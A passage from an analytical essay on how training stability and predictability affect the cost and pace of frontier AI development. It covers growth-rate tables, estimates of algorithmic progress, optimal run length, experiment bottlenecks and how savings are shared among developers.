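| Record cost of a training run since GPT-4 | about 2 | 5 days | 8 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Cost of frontier runs, 2016–2024 | 2.4 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Algorithms and data, 2024 estimate | 3 | 3 days | 5 weeks | 17 weeks |
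| Cost of frontier runs, latest Epoch figure | 3.5 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Training compute | 5 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Algorithms and data, 2026 guess | 10 | 2 days | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |

The three savings roughly span the estimates for research compute. The low estimate covers ordinary waste in final runs, and the high one assumes that a third of all other research compute exists because large runs are unpredictable. Even the largest saving is worth less than a year of growth in any row. The rows overlap, however, because training compute grows partly through higher spending and cheaper chips.

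A saving can have a larger benefit if the developer spends it on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With a return of 1, a permanent 11 percent increase in effort would eventually make algorithms about 11 percent more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That could double the benefit of a 10 percent saving, but the advantage would then stop growing. The true return is uncertain, and published estimates are both above and below 1.

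### Why estimates of algorithmic progress miss stability

None of the main estimates isolates stability. Most compare finished models, so a run that diverged never enters the data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Higher training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier. The top model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

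The study also found large differences between models from the same developer. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Silent failures, fine-tuning and specialisation would all contribute to that gap. The share due to silent failures is unknown, but if they explained a tenth of the gap on a logarithmic scale, they would account for a factor of about 1.45, more than the waste in most published runs. The study also leaves out discarded training, because it calculates compute from each finished model's size and number of training tokens.

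Experiments also undercount the value of stability. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small transformers and measured how much more compute training then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Some, such as a newer kind of normalisation, saved little compute but made training more reliable, a benefit that a compute multiplier barely reflects.

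By extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. Two changes produced 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more in larger runs. If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from training ever larger models with a few good ideas, and developers can get those gains only if the larger runs work. But the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude and didn't test newer methods such as Muon with QK-Clip.

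In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of data from everything else by training small models with different combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed for the same benchmark score by a factor of 12, or 1.51 a year, and the newest model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. At the yearly rate for recipes alone, a 10 percent saving from stability would be worth almost six months of progress.

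The comparison probably understates the contribution of recipes. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 200,000 times fewer than the pre-training of the largest K2-Horizon model. The 2025 recipe included query-key normalization, but it had little chance to prevent a failure in runs that small.

The balance between data and training methods may also be changing. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, noted that core training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but that large developers had since begun to adopt bolder architectures and the Muon optimizer. He thought this could continue as easy gains from better data ran out. Stability would then matter more, because a new architecture or optimizer is far more likely than a cleaner dataset to make training fail in a new way.

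### Do larger runs keep bringing new failures?

Patel and Han argue that work on model recipes has done more to remove limits on scale than to save compute. As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish and memory runs out, and much of the research has gone into fixing these problems. On this view, developers have to make training stable again whenever they scale up, and the compute wasted in a successful run is a poor measure of stability's value.

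Suppose a developer wants to train a model that costs 3.5 times as much as last year's, but the run would diverge without a new fix. Finding the fix saves a full year of growth. If the developer looked only at the finished run, it might see 3 percent waste and conclude that stability had hardly mattered.

Several published runs support this argument. DeepSeek trained V3 without a rollback but had repeated loss spikes with V4. Motif had to modify mHC for its own deep model. Nvidia's engineers still can't explain one of the divergences in their largest four-bit run. On the hardware side, a recovery method that works well on 10,000 GPUs can be too slow on 100,000.

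Some evidence also supports the one-time view. Old fixes, such as query-key normalization, keep working in new models. The share of training time lost also hasn't risen steadily with scale. PaLM lost less than 1 percent of its steps to rewinds in 2022, and Kimi K2 had no loss spikes in 2025. Google's goodput fell only a few percentage points when the company moved to a larger system.

Low losses can hide a lot of new work, however. Moonshot, for instance, had developed QK-Clip before Kimi K2's smooth run. The record therefore fits a problem that needs recurring work better than one solved once. But most of the new failures in the training loss followed a change of design, optimizer or number format, so they don't show that size alone would have caused them. To separate the effect of size from the effects of these changes, a developer would have to train one unchanged recipe at several sizes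 up to the frontier, and nobody has published such a test.

Growth in training runs may repeatedly depend on stability, but larger runs also need electricity, chips and money, so stability doesn't explain all of the growth. It would be the main driver only if it were scarcer than the other three. Frontier developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020 despite training failures, which suggests that stability hasn't been the scarcest input.

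### Longer runs and lost months

Training runs have been getting longer as well as larger. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training had contributed around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months.

The limit exists because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate r, and a run keeps the ones it started with. If the run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts d years, its useful output is proportional to

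d × e^(−rd),

which is highest when d = 1/r. With algorithms improving threefold and chips 1.35-fold a year, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's central estimate. If software really improves tenfold a year, the limit is less than five months.

Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips at once to keep increasing training compute. A run on 200,000 chips for 90 days has about as many hardware failures as one on 100,000 chips for 180 days. But each ten-minute recovery stops twice as many chips, so the share of the run lost to recovery doubles.

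Lost time can set a developer back more than lost compute. If training compute grows fivefold and software improves threefold each year, the frontier's effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year, or by about a quarter each month. A developer that releases a model a month late is as far behind as one that had 20 percent less effective compute. Rolling back 5 percent of a 100-day run delays the model by only five days. A month spent looking for a bug while most of the chips do other work wastes little compute but delays the model much more.

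According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a rival that could copy a new method immediately would still need time for its own training run, perhaps three months. A one-month delay would use up a third of that three-month lead. Anthropic's computing cost about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, based on the nearly $10 billion reported for the quarter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One stalled run would waste far less than a month's spending. The delay also does less lasting harm if the next model still starts on time.

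### If experiments limit progress

Predictability could be worth far more than 10 percent if progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run. Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

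Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and got opposite results from two measures. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted research compute directly, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models.

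Their second model shows where predictability comes in. It defines the number of useful near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute),

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If tests at a thousandth of full size give reliable answers, x is 1,000. At OpenAI in 2024, research compute outside the final runs was about 9.4 times what the final runs used. That would pay for 94 experiments at a tenth of full size, or 940 at a hundredth. A developer that learned to trust the smaller size would gain as many experiments as if its research budget had grown tenfold.

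This is the best case for stability as a driver of progress, but nobody has measured it. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and ten times as many experiments wouldn't produce ten times as much progress. Their data is also weak, because they have only 27 yearly observations and assume that research always used a third as much computing as training. That ratio comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Epoch's estimate for the same year implies almost the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

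Past inventions suggest that the first test often takes little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computing than GPT-2's training used, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. But among the innovations that needed significant computing, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year.

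Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, so he left out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Stability matters most in those later tests. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If a developer could identify these ideas earlier, it would avoid some of its most expensive experiments.

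Full-size tests may also be getting scarcer. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year on average since 2020. If both trends continued, the number of full-size runs that a year's new chips could support would halve every year. Recent growth in training compute may have been slower, though.

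AI systems that do research would make this dispute more important, because they would add a lot of labour but no chips. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought such systems could get more out of limited computing by running smaller experiments, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. All three depend on small or partial runs being a good guide to large ones. The researchers guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

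### Who keeps the savings?

Better stability would probably lower the cost of reaching a given capability without lowering developers' total spending. If training becomes 10 percent cheaper, a developer that does about 11 percent more of it spends as much as before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that falling computing costs have so far led to more use and higher total spending. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. A developer that is short of chips will most likely spend any savings on a larger run or more experiments.

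The size of a developer determines which improvements help it most. Faster recovery helps the companies with the largest clusters most, even when they publish the method. At Meta's expected failure rate, ten-minute recoveries make a job on 100,000 GPUs more than 50 percent longer, but a job on 2,000 GPUs only about 1 percent longer.

Published training recipes can help followers more than leaders, because followers get a working fix without paying for the failed runs that led to it. Motif, for example, used both mHC and QK-Clip. But large developers read the same papers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A published method that saved all three companies 30 percent would leave that ratio unchanged, while the same saving for only the two smaller companies would shrink a tenfold gap to sevenfold.

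Large developers may also gain from reliable forecasts based on small runs. A failed design costs them more because their runs are larger, and Epoch AI suggests that this makes them more likely to stay with proven recipes. Small developers have more reason to try risky designs that could save computing. Reliable forecasts would make such designs cheaper to try for everyone, but the largest developers would avoid the largest losses.
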